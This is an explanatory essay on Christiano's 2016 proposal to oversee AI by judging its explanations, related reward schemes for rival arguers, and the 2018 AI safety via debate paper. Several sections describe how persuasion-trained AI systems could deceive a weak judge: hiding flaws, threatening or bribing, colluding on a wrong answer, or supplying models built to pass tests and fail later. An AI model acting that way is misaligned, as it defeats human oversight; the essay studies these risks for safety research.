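# Christiano's 2016 proposal to oversee AI through human-judged arguments

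## Judging an action by the explanation given for it

In the mid-2010s the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked whether people could oversee an AI system by judging the explanations that come with its actions. The worry behind the question is that capable systems will propose things nobody can evaluate unaided. If a system proposes a trading strategy, or the design of another AI, the person in charge may be unable to tell a good proposal from a bad one, and so unable to reward the good ones during training. Christiano's idea was to have AI systems explain the action in detail, including its flaws and the alternatives, and to count the action as good if the person would approve of it after hearing all that. He set this out in a short blog post, of which Arbital's *Human arguments and AI control* is a full copy. (Arbital was a website for explanatory articles that mirrored his blog.)

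In this exploratory post, Christiano poses a question, sketches an experiment with human experts and a lay judge, and mentions in passing that one could reward whichever of two experts is more persuasive. He reports no results and knew of no literature on the subject. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) later made a more developed proposal in *AI safety via debate*, suggesting that two AI systems be trained to debate each other before a human judge. The 2016 date for the earlier post is approximate. Arbital's copy is undated, and the nearest evidence is that Christiano last edited an index page for the mirrored posts on 2 February 2016, so the post probably dates from about then or somewhat before.

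Christiano was then finishing a doctorate in learning theory, the mathematical study of what machines can learn from data. He joined OpenAI as an intern in 2016, according to a newsletter on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. Introducing him on the podcast AXRP, Filan (2021) said that he later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team and then worked at the Alignment Research Center. In *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, Christiano described the blog, called "AI control", as speculations on the design of safe, efficient AI systems and credited a grant from the Future of Life Institute.

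Christiano's post, mirrored on Arbital as *Scalable AI control*, defines "AI control" as the problem of getting AI systems to do what we want, to the best of their abilities. Most researchers now call this alignment, and "AI control" now has the narrower meaning of limiting the harm a system can do even if it is misaligned. AI systems might be better at pursuing other goals than at serving human values, and Christiano's more precise goal was to shrink that gap. The gap could arise if developers get very good at building systems that pursue simple, explicit objectives, or objectives defined by the system's own experience, as in reinforcement learning. Human values may be neither kind of objective. In that case, the best systems would optimize a proxy for what people want, which might not be good enough.

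Testing is not always enough to judge what AI systems produce. In another post from the blog, Arbital's *Adversarial collaboration*, Christiano imagined an employer whose staff are much smarter than he is. If they design the layout of a chip, he can test each layout and pay by results. If they design an AI that will act on its own in the world, testing doesn't settle whether it shares his values, even after it is built, because an AI that shared the employees' values would have reason to look as if it shared his for as long as he was watching. He could refuse to reward any proposal until he understands it and finds it clearly good. But then the employees will work on convincing him, and he should worry that most compelling ideas aren't good. The explanation proposal starts from this difficulty.

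### Two standards for a good action

Christiano contrasts two definitions. Call the person who hears the explanation and decides the judge.

- **The explanation standard.** An action is good to the extent that the judge would approve it "after hearing a detailed explanation assessing its advantages, disadvantages, and alternatives".
- **The reflection standard.** An action is good to the extent that the judge would approve it "after an extensive and idealized process of reflection".

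One of his examples is a consumer who has to choose financial products with the "help" of finance professionals. In a version with an AI system in place of the professionals and illustrative figures, a woman of 60 has $50,000 that she will need in five years. The AI recommends a note from a bank that pays 5% a year. After five years she gets her $50,000 back, unless the stock market has fallen by more than 40%, in which case she loses the same share of her money as the market has lost. Her alternative is a government bond at 4%.

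Leave out interest on interest, and suppose that any crash would halve the market. Without a crash the note earns her $12,500 and the bond $10,000, so the note is $2,500 better. With a crash she loses $25,000 of her capital and ends up $22,500 worse off than with the bond. If *p* is the probability of a crash, the note's average advantage is

2,500 − 25,000*p* dollars,

which is positive only when *p* is below 10%. At 4% the note looks $1,500 better than the bond. At 15% it looks $1,250 worse, and that is before counting how much more a large loss would hurt her than a small gain would help.

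Under the explanation standard, someone has to explain to her what the crash condition means, why the bank is willing to pay an extra percentage point, and what the bond would do for her instead. The recommendation is good to the extent that she approves of it after hearing the explanation. She can't work out *p* herself, so she gets it from the explanation, along with whatever reasons the AI offers for believing it.

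Under the reflection standard, she would have years to study the history of markets and the bank's accounts, and to think about what losing half her savings at 65 would be like, without fatigue or anyone trying to sell her something. The purchase is good to the extent that she would approve of it after that reflection.

Christiano thought the reflection standard was a conceptually useful ingredient for AI control and the explanation standard was "a lot more actionable". He doesn't elaborate, but the reason seems fairly clear. A developer can have an AI write an explanation, show it to a person, record the verdict and use that verdict as a reward in training. Nobody observes the verdict that would follow idealized reflection, so it can't serve as a reward, but it can be used to describe a mistake. If the AI persuades the woman to choose the note by giving a figure of 4%, and long study would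 have led her to a figure of 15% and to the bond, then the two standards give different verdicts and her approval was little evidence that the note was the right choice.

### Explanations that aim to compel

In Christiano's setup, developers train AI systems to produce compelling explanations. He does not assume that the systems are honest or want to help. The developers do not reward honesty directly because that would require someone who could check it, and the original problem is that no one can.

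The judge therefore has to separate good actions from bad ones on the strength of the explanations alone, when an AI has chosen those explanations for their effect on the judge. It helps to write this down. Let *J*(*a*, *e*) be how strongly the judge approves of action *a* after hearing explanation *e*. In the simplest version, a system whose reward is *J* will look for whichever pair of action and explanation scores highest. For that search to end in a good action, the most compelling explanation of any bad action must score lower than the most compelling explanation of some good one:

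max over *e* of *J*(bad action, *e*) < max over *e* of *J*(good action, *e*).

This requirement is much stronger than requiring the judge to be right most of the time. Suppose that only one in a hundred possible explanations of a bad action would fool her. An AI that picked an explanation at random would fool her 1% of the time. An AI that could try out 100 explanations on an accurate model of her, each with an independent 1% chance, would have a 63% chance of finding at least one that works. With 500 tries, the chance is over 99%. Real explanations wouldn't be independent (a judge who sees through one version of a trick will probably see through similar ones), so these numbers are only illustrative. Still, more search can only raise the AI's chance of fooling her.

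Christiano also expected the explanations to be long and rich. They may depend on unfamiliar concepts and complex reasoning, which need explanations of their own. In the note example, the probability of a crash comes from a statistical model, and the woman can't assess it without some idea of the model's assumptions and which decades of data it used. She needs each of these further explanations, but the AI could mislead her in any of them.

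The explanation must also cover the alternatives and the evidence against the conclusion. Christiano remarks that the result may look more like "arguments" than an explanation, even though nobody in this setup is explicitly playing against anybody else. A system that earns its reward from approval has little reason to discuss the bond unless leaving it out would make the judge suspicious. Christiano eases this problem by dropping the assumption of a single author and letting different parts of the explanation come from systems with different goals. One system might present the note while another earns its reward by finding flaws in it. That changes the inequality above, since a bad action now needs an explanation that stays compelling after a capable critic has contributed to it.

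### What has to be true for this to work

Christiano did not claim that the explanation standard works. He asked whether it is feasible even in principle, or whether there is an inherent gap between the conclusions a system can reach and those it can convincingly justify to someone else. He doesn't break the hope down into premises, but it seems to need four:

1. For a good action, there exists an explanation that would bring the judge to approve it in the time available.
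2. The AI system is able to produce that explanation.
3. The judge can tell it from the best explanation that an AI could produce for a bad action.
4. What the judge approves after a good explanation is what the judge would approve after long reflection.

Adequate explanations may not always exist. Christiano compares the sophisticated AI to a brilliant expert who struggles to explain their reasoning to a layperson. Some of what experts know comes from having seen thousands of cases, and a summary may not be as convincing as the cases themselves. If an AI's conclusions are like that, some good actions will have no explanation that the judge could follow in an afternoon, and a careful judge will reject them. This is a fairly safe way to fail, but it could sacrifice a lot of value. Christiano has since illustrated the choice with an AI that proposes a particular design for a particle accelerator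 and justifies it with an inscrutable argument from physics. The overseer can approve such proposals and see whether the consequences are good, or refuse them and give up many things the AI could do. Someone who always refuses will fall behind people who don't, and Christiano wanted to minimize this gap in performance.

The AI may also be unable to explain itself, which is a separate problem. Christiano compared such an AI to a four-year-old, who can't fully explain their reasoning even to a patient listener. A system might reach excellent conclusions without understanding what its listener knows or finds confusing. Christiano called building systems that can explain themselves a major and complementary research question, but the post covers only the human ability to evaluate explanations.

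A judge who can't tell the best explanation of a good action from the best explanation of a bad one will approve harmful actions, and training will then reward the system for finding more of them. How well people can tell these apart is an empirical question, so Christiano wanted to test it with human experts.

The post gives the least attention to the link between approval and reflection. That link could fail even if every statement in the explanation were true and nothing important were missing. The woman might hear the correct probability of a crash, understand it, and buy the note anyway because at 60 she finds it hard to care about being poor at 70. Comparing a judge's answers with those of experts would reveal little about this sort of error, because the experts know about markets but have no special knowledge of what she would want on reflection.

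### Wei Dai's objection and Christiano's reply

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who designed an early form of digital money and has long written about AI risk, examined this last premise most closely. He and Christiano argued in online comment threads about Christiano's wider approach, particularly ALBA, a scheme in which people use the AI systems they have already trained to help them train more capable ones. They were not discussing the post on explanations, but their disagreement applies to it too, because human judgment is the final authority in both cases.

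Wei Dai thought that people are bad at philosophy and need a good deal of protection while they do it. He said human opinion tends to converge on ideas that can be checked easily, such as by experiment or mathematical proof, and to diverge on others, such as political and religious beliefs. Questions about what one ultimately values are also hard to check. He read Christiano's plans as putting people in a very hostile environment for such questions, where they would have to process possibly adversarial messages from superintelligent AIs under time pressure.

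Christiano illustrated this with a story. Your AI receives a proposal from a trading partner to merge the two sides' AI systems under a new design. The message contains arguments that the design is safer and divides control fairly, along with a claim that every second of delay weakens your bargaining position. Your AI finds no obvious flaw but doesn't know how to evaluate several of the arguments, so it asks you what to do. It also warns you against reading those arguments, because a superintelligent AI wrote them and they might take over your thinking.

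Christiano replied that his approach needs much less philosophy than this suggests. The AI has to want to defer to human views about philosophy, and it has to understand roughly how people want to reflect and how they want to manage their uncertainty in the meantime. When a case is unclear, it can ask the humans. He compared it to an employee who thinks a hundred times faster than his employer but is terrible at philosophy, and who could still understand how to defer to the employer on philosophical questions. As for time pressure, he thought people could give much of their philosophical input during training, provided the AI could learn from it. He also thought "remaining in control" had a philosophically simple and apparently adequate definition, so a person could be wrong about deep questions, keep control, and correct the error later.

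Wei Dai wasn't persuaded. He asked how an employee with no talent for philosophy would recognize a philosophical problem. Most people, he argued, have little idea that they should feel confused about ethics or decision theory, and an AI trained on their judgments might not notice either. Christiano granted that the bargaining story raised something he hadn't considered, but he doubted that the loss was large. He eventually said that they were repeating the same arguments.

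His reply is weaker when applied to the explanation standard than in its original setting. An AI that hands unclear questions back to a human is useful if the human can then think undisturbed. Under the explanation standard, the human already makes the decision after listening to systems that developers have trained to be compelling, so handing the question back returns it to the person whose judgment is in doubt. This probably matters little for many actions, such as choosing a chip layout, which doesn't depend on anyone's theory of ethics. It matters more for decisions that are hard to reverse or that involve disputes about what to value.

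Part of the reply still holds. If a judge can recognize which actions leave her free to reconsider, she can favor them and put off the questions she is bad at. The woman with $50,000 may not know the probability of a crash, or how she will feel about money at 70, but she can ask whether she could sell the note after a year. This narrower policy requires her approval to match her reflective verdict on one fairly simple question, whether she can still change her mind. But the AI would be explaining the answer to that question too, with the same incentive to make it sound reassuring.

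## Three schemes for rewarding rival arguers

In Christiano's setup, the judge can influence the experts only by controlling what they earn. Arbital's copy of the post contains one example, which he calls simple and classical. The judge asks one expert for a recommendation, asks another to argue against it, and rewards whichever is more persuasive. For the woman with $50,000, two finance professionals who don't care what happens to her savings might take these roles, with one recommending the bank's note and the other trying to talk her out of it.

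Suppose she pays the winner a reward *R*. Let *b* be the probability that she sides with the critic when the recommendation is bad, and *f* the probability that she does when it is good. A good recommendation then earns the first expert (*b* − *f*)*R* more on average than a bad one. So she doesn't need to be right every time, as long as criticism works better against bad recommendations than against good ones. But if the difference is small, a commission can easily exceed it. If *R* is $1,000, *b* is 60% and *f* is 40%, a good recommendation earns the expert an extra $200 on average, so a bank that pays a $300 commission on its bad note will get the recommendation. Christiano sets such commissions aside by assuming that the judge has more or less complete control over the experts' incentives, as developers do over an AI's training.

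He adds that he has written about "one possible mechanism", which he is very interested to test. He doesn't name it, and it is unclear which text he meant. *Adversarial collaboration* is a natural candidate, since it develops the two-expert example and Christiano lists it in the index of the same blog. Another is a betting scheme that Christiano (2014), in *Of arguments and wagers*, thought simple enough to try out in practice. (He gave the year himself, in a comment on a later repost.)

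### Paying a critic

In *Adversarial collaboration*, which Arbital reproduces without a date, an employer whose staff are much smarter than he is divides them into two teams. Team A tries to provide an idea that he thinks is good, and Team B tries to convince him that it isn't.

Ideally, team B would be smarter than team A, know more and have longer to think. The size of its advantage should depend on how much harm delay would do compared with accepting a bad idea. Christiano would also like team B to know everything team A knows and to eavesdrop on its thinking, and he suggests that two AI systems might share a mental state. If team A then hides a flaw it knows about, team B knows about it too and can earn a reward by revealing it. This doesn't expose flaws that neither team has noticed, and team B must still get the employer to understand the flaws it finds.

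A critic this strong may be able to find fault with anything. Christiano isn't very worried about this, because he would allow several rounds of rebuttal, in which team A can defend its idea or change it, and would require team B to find significant flaws. The employer should probably still use team A's chip layout, for example, if team B can improve it by 1%. But the employer then has to judge how serious a flaw is, and team B has an incentive to exaggerate.

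Team B also has reason to try any trick that works on the employer. It may say that the problems are serious but too subtle to explain, appeal to his emotions, or threaten him. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), a paper on the later debate game, includes bribery among such tactics and notes that an arguer needn't be able to carry out its promises and threats, provided the judge believes it can. Christiano's remedy is to call some outcomes a tie. In a tie, the employer neither uses the idea nor rewards team B, so team B gains nothing by frightening him out of a good plan. The drawback is that some flaws really are serious and too subtle to explain, and if team B gets no reward for reporting them, it will look for other kinds.

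The employer also has to choose whether to reward team A for any plan that sounds good or only for plans that survive team B's scrutiny. If sounding good is enough, team A has no reason to fix flaws that are hard to spot, and the employer may have to reject a lot of plans. If the plan has to survive scrutiny, team A has a reason to remove flaws, but it has just as much reason to design the plan so that team B can't explain the flaws that remain. Christiano thought it better to reward plans that sound good, if that works, because the employer can feel more comfortable when team B finds no holes in a plan that nobody designed to withstand its scrutiny.

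Whether he is right depends on how team A would respond. Suppose that team B never talks the employer out of a sound plan, that a share *g* of team A's plans are sound, and that a flawed plan gets past team B with probability *m*. The share of accepted plans that are sound is then

*g* / (*g* + (1 − *g*)*m*).

In an invented example, 20% of team A's plans are sound when it only has to sound good, and 5% of the flawed ones are accepted. About 83% of accepted plans are then sound, and the employer considers roughly four plans for each one he accepts. When plans have to survive scrutiny, perhaps half are sound, but 40% of the flawed ones are accepted because team A has learned to hide their flaws. Only 71% of accepted plans are then sound. But if hiding flaws is difficult and only 10% of the flawed plans are accepted, the figure is 91%, and rewarding survival is both safer and quicker. Christiano's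 text doesn't settle which case is more realistic.

Christiano suggests that a better-equipped team C might combine the advantages of both arrangements. In one version, team A tries to survive team B's criticism, and team C then looks for further flaws. Team A's reward doesn't depend on what team C finds, so it has no reason to design the plan to get past team C. In another version, team A tries only to be plausible, and team C coaches the employer before he hears the plan. Team C is penalized if the employer accepts a plan that team B later overturns. That penalty seems too simple, since team C could avoid it by coaching the employer to reject everything or to ignore team B.

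Christiano did not present any of these ideas as a complete solution, and he listed several others to combine with them. The employer could hire people only slightly smarter than himself, or ask for the kind of idea that can be shown to be bad if it is bad. He could also withhold the reward until he has seen the idea in action, and have team B help design the tests.

### Betting on what the judge will conclude

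The 2014 betting scheme is mostly meant to save time, because a judge who hears every proposal, criticism and rebuttal will soon run out of it. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about whether a higher minimum wage is a good way to spend money on reducing poverty, and each wants to persuade Judy. Judy can invite them to bet $100 on which of them she would agree with after hearing them out. If one declines, she can declare the matter settled and skip the argument. The bet is about what Judy will believe, not about the minimum wage itself, so she can settle it without knowing the true answer.

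Alice and Bob can also bet at other odds. If Alice will stake at most 3 against 1 on winning, and Bob will take the other side, Judy can estimate that she would end up agreeing with Alice about 75% of the time.

Often Alice and Bob are both too confident to agree on odds. Suppose each believes they have a two-thirds chance of winning, so each will stake 20 points against 10 of Judy's. Judy takes 20 points from the loser and gives 10 to the winner. She nets 10 points whoever wins, so the bets give her no reason to favor either of them. If a point stands for a minute of her time, listening is worthwhile for her if the argument takes less than 10 minutes. For a longer argument, she can raise the stakes. At 40 points against 20, she would net 20, unless Alice or Bob backs down first.

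Low stakes reveal little about what Alice believes, because she might risk ten cents to win one cent just to help persuade Judy. Higher stakes make false confidence expensive, but the bets then also depend on the arguers' attitudes to risk. One commenter on Christiano's post, Sebastian Marshall, doubted that he would bet at 80 to 1 on something he was 99% sure of, since anyone willing to take the other side probably knew something he didn't. That bet breaks even at 98.8%, so a slight loss of confidence would put him off. Another commenter, cousin_it, objected that the odds would depend on which arguer was richer. Christiano replied that the scheme works if one of them is willing to risk as much as Judy's time is worth. If neither is, Judy can risk some of her own attention by giving the arguers a budget of minutes to bet with.

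A later proposal, *AI safety via market making*, also uses forecasts of the judge's opinion, but without two people betting. One model predicts what a human will think about a question at the end of the procedure, and another writes text meant to move the human's opinion as far as possible from that prediction.

Betting on the whole question saves Judy at most one argument. She saves more when Alice and Bob bet on its parts. Alice might offer a short summary of what a study shows, and Bob might counter that the analysis is so bad that Judy should ignore it. They can then bet on which statement Judy would find more helpful as a summary in the original argument. If their odds agree, Judy uses them and moves on. If not, she hears the smaller argument and collects her profit. The smaller argument can contain further claims to bet on, so Judy can learn what she would have believed about many claims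 while examining only a few.

Judy has to interpret each claim as she would have at the start. If Bob says that the ellipsoid algorithm (a method for solving optimization problems) is "efficient", he can't win by explaining later that computer scientists use the word in a technical sense. Without this rule, an arguer could mislead Judy with a statement and then defend it under a definition she had never heard.

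When there are many bets, Christiano replaces dollars with "attention points", each worth perhaps a minute of Judy's time. At the start, Judy hands out enough points to cover the total time she is willing to spend on the issue, and an arguer who runs out can make no more claims. His rule of thumb is that with *N* comparable claims, no stake should exceed 1/√*N* of the total pool. With 100 claims and a pool of 600 points, the limit is a tenth of the pool, or 60 points.

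The square root comes from how luck adds up. If an arguer wins or loses a stake *s* on each of *N* independent coin flips, the typical swing in the total is *s*√*N*. Over 100 claims at 60 points each, the typical swing is 600 points, so luck alone could easily bankrupt an honest arguer. At 6 points each, it is only 60.

But lower stakes also save Judy less time. Christiano measures the saving by comparing the pool with the total stakes, which represent the time she would need to evaluate every claim. At 60 points a claim, the stakes total 6,000 points, so 10 hours of attention cover 100 hours of claims. At 6 points, they total 600, and she saves nothing. In general, the ratio of the total stakes to the pool is √*N* times the typical swing as a fraction of the pool. To keep that swing to a tenth of the pool and still save nine-tenths of her time, Judy would need 10,000 claims. Christiano noted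 that the saving can grow exponentially if each claim rests on its own recursive argument, and the scheme probably needs this to be worthwhile.

An arguer who expects to lose may also want the outcome to depend more on luck. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* describes how losing players in games like Go complicate the position on purpose, and predicts something similar in arguments between AI systems.

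Christiano's example is a dispute about how many trees there are in North America. Alice and Bob are experts, and Judy knows nothing about it. In the easiest case, both experts know all the facts and one of them wants to mislead her. They split the total into figures for Canada, the United States and Mexico. If their totals differ, they must differ about at least one country, so they split that one again, perhaps into the land east and west of the Mississippi. Eventually they disagree about the trees on a particular hill, which is easy to resolve. The continent covers about 25 million square kilometers, so 25 halvings would bring them to less than one square kilometer. A dishonest expert who expects this process shouldn't be willing to stake much on a false total.

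Real experts don't know how many trees stand on each hill. They have estimates from different methods and information, and Christiano expected them to break the question down by these considerations more often than by geography. Alice then expects to win an argument over a false estimate with high probability, but not certainty. If both sides are very unsure about the small areas, splitting the question further may give Judy nothing she can check.

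### When the arguers want the same wrong answer

The betting scheme gives Alice and Bob a reason to resolve disputes without Judy. If each thinks they have a 60% chance of winning, each will stake 15 points against 10 of hers, and together they will lose 5 points to her whatever she decides. They would do better to settle the dispute in any way that costs less than 5 points, such as doing more research, asking another expert, or paying Judy for a quick opinion on one key issue. Christiano counts this as an advantage, since better-informed arguers give Judy better odds.

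The experts save the same 5 points if they agree on something false. Judy will see two experts who decline to bet against each other and take their figure as a consensus. This temptation doesn't arise in the two-expert example, because the judge pays a fixed reward to one of the two, and each can gain from it only at the other's expense. Those experts would collude only if they had some interest outside the game.

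Cousin_it thought the betting scheme worked best for yes/no questions. On anything more complicated, Alice and Bob could cooperate to mislead Judy, which would be especially scary if they were AIs. For example, if there are 300 billion trees, Alice could argue for 500 billion and Bob for 400 billion, and Judy would be choosing between two wrong answers. The commenter suggested that to prevent this, a non-expert would need a way to check a malicious expert's work, not just judge between two malicious experts.

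Christiano replied that the scheme works if one of the experts advocates for the truth. He didn't think the number of possible answers was the essential problem, since two experts who both want Judy to say "yes" can also mislead her on a yes/no question. More answers do make it less likely that an expert will happen to want to defend the right one. In general, he said, the scheme relies on some experts wanting to argue for the truth because it is the truth.

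This is a reasonable hope for public arguments among people, where someone often does care what is true. It is much harder to rely on when overseeing AI. The post on explanations deliberately assumes experts who don't care, and if that is right, the rewards themselves have to give someone a reason to defend the right answer.

*Adversarial collaboration* has a version of the same problem. Team B might criticize a plan too gently because it wants the employer to accept it, and team A, knowing this, might propose a plan that team B will like. Christiano would make the rewards large enough that both teams care far more about winning than about which plans the employer accepts. He would also hire a new team A after a rejection, so that the old one can't earn more by having its first plan rejected. These measures seem adequate against mild preferences. They would do less against two AI systems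 that both badly want the same outcome in the world, because there might be no reward in the game that they want more.

### One advisor on the judge's side

In *Advisor games*, an undated post, Christiano starts by assuming that one of the arguers is on the judge's side. He is trying to define what makes a machine learning system understandable. He proposes that someone who understands why a decision is good can tell it from a bad one by looking at explanations, without trying both. A computer vision system would be understandable in this sense if it could convince a blind person that its output was correct.

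The game has a friendly advisor, an adversarial advisor and a human judge. The friendly advisor tries to help the judge get a high score on the underlying task, and the adversarial advisor tries to make the score low, but the judge doesn't know at the start which is which. In medical diagnosis, for example, each advisor proposes a diagnosis, and the judge can question them before choosing. The advisors might justify their answers, cite past cases or find problems in each other's reasoning. A solution specifies an algorithm for the friendly advisor and a procedure for the judge. It succeeds if the judge does well however the adversarial advisor behaves.

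Christiano says the game has a "glaring flaw". Researchers can win it by choosing an algorithm that works, having the friendly advisor run it, and telling the judge to trust whichever advisor ran it correctly. The judge can check which one did without repeating the computation.

Suppose that the algorithm takes a million steps and the advisors report different outputs. They agree about the input, so the judge asks each for the contents of the computer's memory after step 500,000. If their answers match, the disagreement arises in the second half; otherwise, it arises in the first. The judge keeps halving the disputed stretch until, after about 20 rounds (2 to the power of 20 is 1,048,576), only one step remains. The advisors agree about the memory before that step and disagree about it afterwards, and the judge can check the step by hand. To stop an advisor from changing its answers, each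 one commits to its memory states in advance with a Merkle tree, which condenses the data into a short fingerprint and allows anyone to check a single piece against it later.

This procedure exposes any advisor that lies about the algorithm's output, but it proves only that the other advisor followed the algorithm. If a statistical model gives a 4% probability of a market crash, the woman with $50,000 could use repeated halving to confirm that figure is the model's output, but she would not learn whether the model is any good. Christiano wanted to avoid having to trust algorithms, and this solution removes only the need to trust whoever runs them. The tree dispute is different because it ends at a hill where Judy can count real trees.

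Christiano proposed four patches. The rules could limit how much of their training data advisors keep, or how much time they have to rerun that training, so that they can't prove they followed a particular training procedure and have to justify the decision more directly. The rules could keep the judge from having any special knowledge of the friendly advisor's algorithm, except perhaps a short briefing on how to read its explanations. They could require a judging procedure that is simple or that would carry over to many algorithms and tasks. Or researchers could leave the rules unchanged and inspect each solution to decide whether it would still work if the underlying algorithm broke down. Christiano found none of these very satisfactory. The last comes closest to what he wanted, but it relies on the researchers' own sense of what counts as trusting an algorithm.

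Another possible solution is to have each advisor commit to a model, test both models on data that the judge picks at random, and trust the better one. This works when the test data resemble the cases that matter. Otherwise, an adversarial advisor can supply a model that does well on the test but is designed to fail afterwards. Penalizing complicated models might help, since designing a model to fail this way probably makes it more complicated, but an adversary that found a slightly simpler model would defeat the penalty.

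Christiano added a fast, simple arbiter for decisions too numerous for a human to judge, such as how a robot should move a joint during a fraction of a second. The arbiter gives the advisors a chance to settle their disagreement and calls in the human if they can't. It keeps track of each advisor's identity across rounds, so it can learn to ignore one that keeps giving bad advice.

Researchers would have to test a solution by building the strongest adversarial advisors they could, with access to everything that went into the friendly one. Otherwise, Christiano warned, a team with an unusually eloquent advisor could publish a "solution" in which the judge believes whichever advisor is more eloquent. That solution would fail once somebody built a more eloquent adversary.

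## What the 2018 debate proposal kept and changed

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed a single game for training AI systems to argue before a judge. It has five steps:

1. Two AI systems, the debaters, see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the debate and decides who won.
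5. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is exactly the other's loss, and each debater tries to maximize its chance of winning.

The judge might be instructed to choose whichever debater said the most useful true thing. Developers would train the debaters by self-play, in which a system improves by competing against copies of itself, as the strongest Go programs did. The proposal depends on its central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, the best way to win is to give a true answer and defend it well. The authors regard this as an empirical claim that may hold for some judges and questions but not others.

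The 2018 proposal's main example is a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers, because the debate follows only the point in dispute. If Alice had answered "Bali" by switching to Hawaii, she should have lost for abandoning Alaska.

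### Why a weak judge might be enough

A beginner at Go can't tell whether an expert's move is good. But if two experts play on from that move, the beginner can count the score at the end. The finished game is evidence about the move, even though a full justification of the move would have to cover all the games that could have followed.

Irving and colleagues make this precise with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. They replace the human judge with an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Alone, such a judge can decide the problems in the class P. If one debater can give it a proposed solution to check, it can decide those in NP, which includes puzzles like sudoku that are easy to check but may be hard to solve. If a second debater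 can reply, Alice wins when

there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = yes,

where *q* is the question, *x* is Alice's statement and *y* is Bob's reply. Every further statement adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem states that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal debate gives the right answer. Perfect play in Go with a limit on turns is one such problem. Another is counting the primes below an enormous number, which the debaters can settle by repeated halving until the judge has a single number to check.

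The theorem assumes that the judge never makes a mistake and that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally. People and trained AI systems meet none of these conditions, and "AI Safety via Debate" presents the result as an analogy. Randomness is also a problem, because in a simulation of the stock market, a dishonest debater could choose the random fluctuations so that each day looks plausible but the overall result is extremely improbable. Repeatedly halving the period would never reveal a faulty day. The paper leaves open how to debate such simulations in a natural way.

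### A test with handwritten digits

The experiment in the 2018 paper used a neural network as the judge instead of a human. The network was trained to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images, by looking at a few bright pixels chosen at random. It was right 59.4% of the time with 6 pixels and 48.2% with 4.

In each debate, both players saw the whole image. The honest player argued for the correct digit, and the liar committed in advance to a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels, and the network picked whichever of the two digits better fit those pixels. The honest player won 88.9% of the time with 6 pixels and 85.2% with 4.

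The liar's commitment to one answer made a large difference. Without it, the liar won if the network guessed any wrong digit, and the honest player won only 74.4% of the time with 6 pixels and 59.7% with 4. This supports having the debaters state their answers at the start. The most successful lies were that a digit was an 8 or a 9, probably because players could reveal only bright pixels, so an honest player could not show a dark spot where an 8 would have a stroke.

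The result is encouraging but narrow. A player could choose misleading pixels but couldn't lie about them, whereas a debater using words can lie. The researchers also decided which player would be honest, and the players chose their moves by searching possible continuations with full access to the judge. The experiment therefore shows that this particular network was easier to convince of the truth than of a falsehood, but not that self-play would make a system honest.

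People at OpenAI also played an informal version in which a human judge decided whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each debater could say anything but reveal only one pixel. In their announcement, Irving and colleagues reported that the honest player tended to win. They usually limited how quickly the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, because it is hard to invent a detailed lie on the spot.

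### Differences from the post on explanations

The 2018 debate proposal kept the weak judge and the reward for persuasion from Christiano's earlier post. Both texts recommend starting with human arguers, because the AI systems of the time couldn't argue well enough. Both also raise the concern that people may be more honest than their incentives require. In the post that Arbital reproduces, Christiano warned that experts might "play nice" or be bad at deception. Irving and colleagues suggested assigning sides at random, so that one person has to lie.

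The 2018 proposal added self-play, in which the same network can argue both sides. This keeps one debater from winning merely because it is stronger. Nothing in Christiano's 2016 post makes the two experts equally skilled.

The debaters can also choose their answers, whereas Christiano's second expert has to oppose the first even when the recommendation is good. In debate, if the bond is the better choice for the woman with $50,000, both systems can recommend it. In a 2018 comment on the paper, Wei Dai asked what such a debate would look like, since there would be nothing to argue about. Irving replied that once both debaters give the same true answer, the rest of the game doesn't matter. He thought the important question was what happens close to that point, for example whether debaters would want to agree on an answer that is slightly wrong. Like Wei Dai, he was dissatisfied with the existing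 picture of near-optimal debates.

A third change is that the judge hears one line of argument instead of a full explanation. This saves a great deal of time, but it works less well when an answer rests on many weak pieces of evidence, as the probability of a market crash might rest on ten. Irving and colleagues would have the debaters state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent can attack only overconfident claims. Wei Dai objected that even a well-calibrated debater will be overconfident about some pieces. Her opponent can concentrate on half of her points, spend twice as long on each, and attack the one where she erred most. Christiano was fairly optimistic that some mechanism could fix this.

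Finally, the person who uses the system may never hear an argument. After training, developers can use only a debater's opening answer. The user would then get a recommendation that had not been debated, from a system whose training had supposedly made its answers able to survive a debate. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving described two more careful options. The system could play out a thousand debates internally before answering, or the user could judge a few debates on a question she cares about.

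### Where the idea came from

There is only indirect evidence that the 2018 proposal developed directly from Christiano's post. The paper doesn't cite the post. Its authors write that they "found debate while trying to better understand amplification". Amplification is Christiano's proposal to train an AI on the answers of a person who splits a question into parts and consults copies of the AI about them.

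Irving gave a similar account in the 2019 interview. While thinking about amplification and talking to Christiano, he worried that splitting every question into parts would be too inefficient to compete with unsafe methods. He had also imagined training one module to explain an AI's answers, another to explain the explanations, and so on, which seemed ridiculous. Then the Go program AlphaGo showed how much a system could gain by searching through moves and countermoves. Irving realized that if each module looked for flaws in the previous one's output, the chain would become a zero-sum game.

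In debate, the AI systems can also raise questions that a person would have to think of in amplification. Irving's example was a group discussing a job applicant, none of whom notices that the applicant's name is influencing them. One of the AI systems can point this out even if nobody thinks to ask about it.

Irving's account starts from an AI that explains its answers, which is very close to the post, but he doesn't mention the post there. Christiano had considered debates before Irving joined OpenAI in 2017. In the 2018 discussion with Wei Dai, he said his main argument for debates in 2015 had been that a strategic debater could steer training toward an error buried deep in a tree of questions. The post probably influenced the paper through Christiano, who helped write both, but the only origin the authors describe is amplification.

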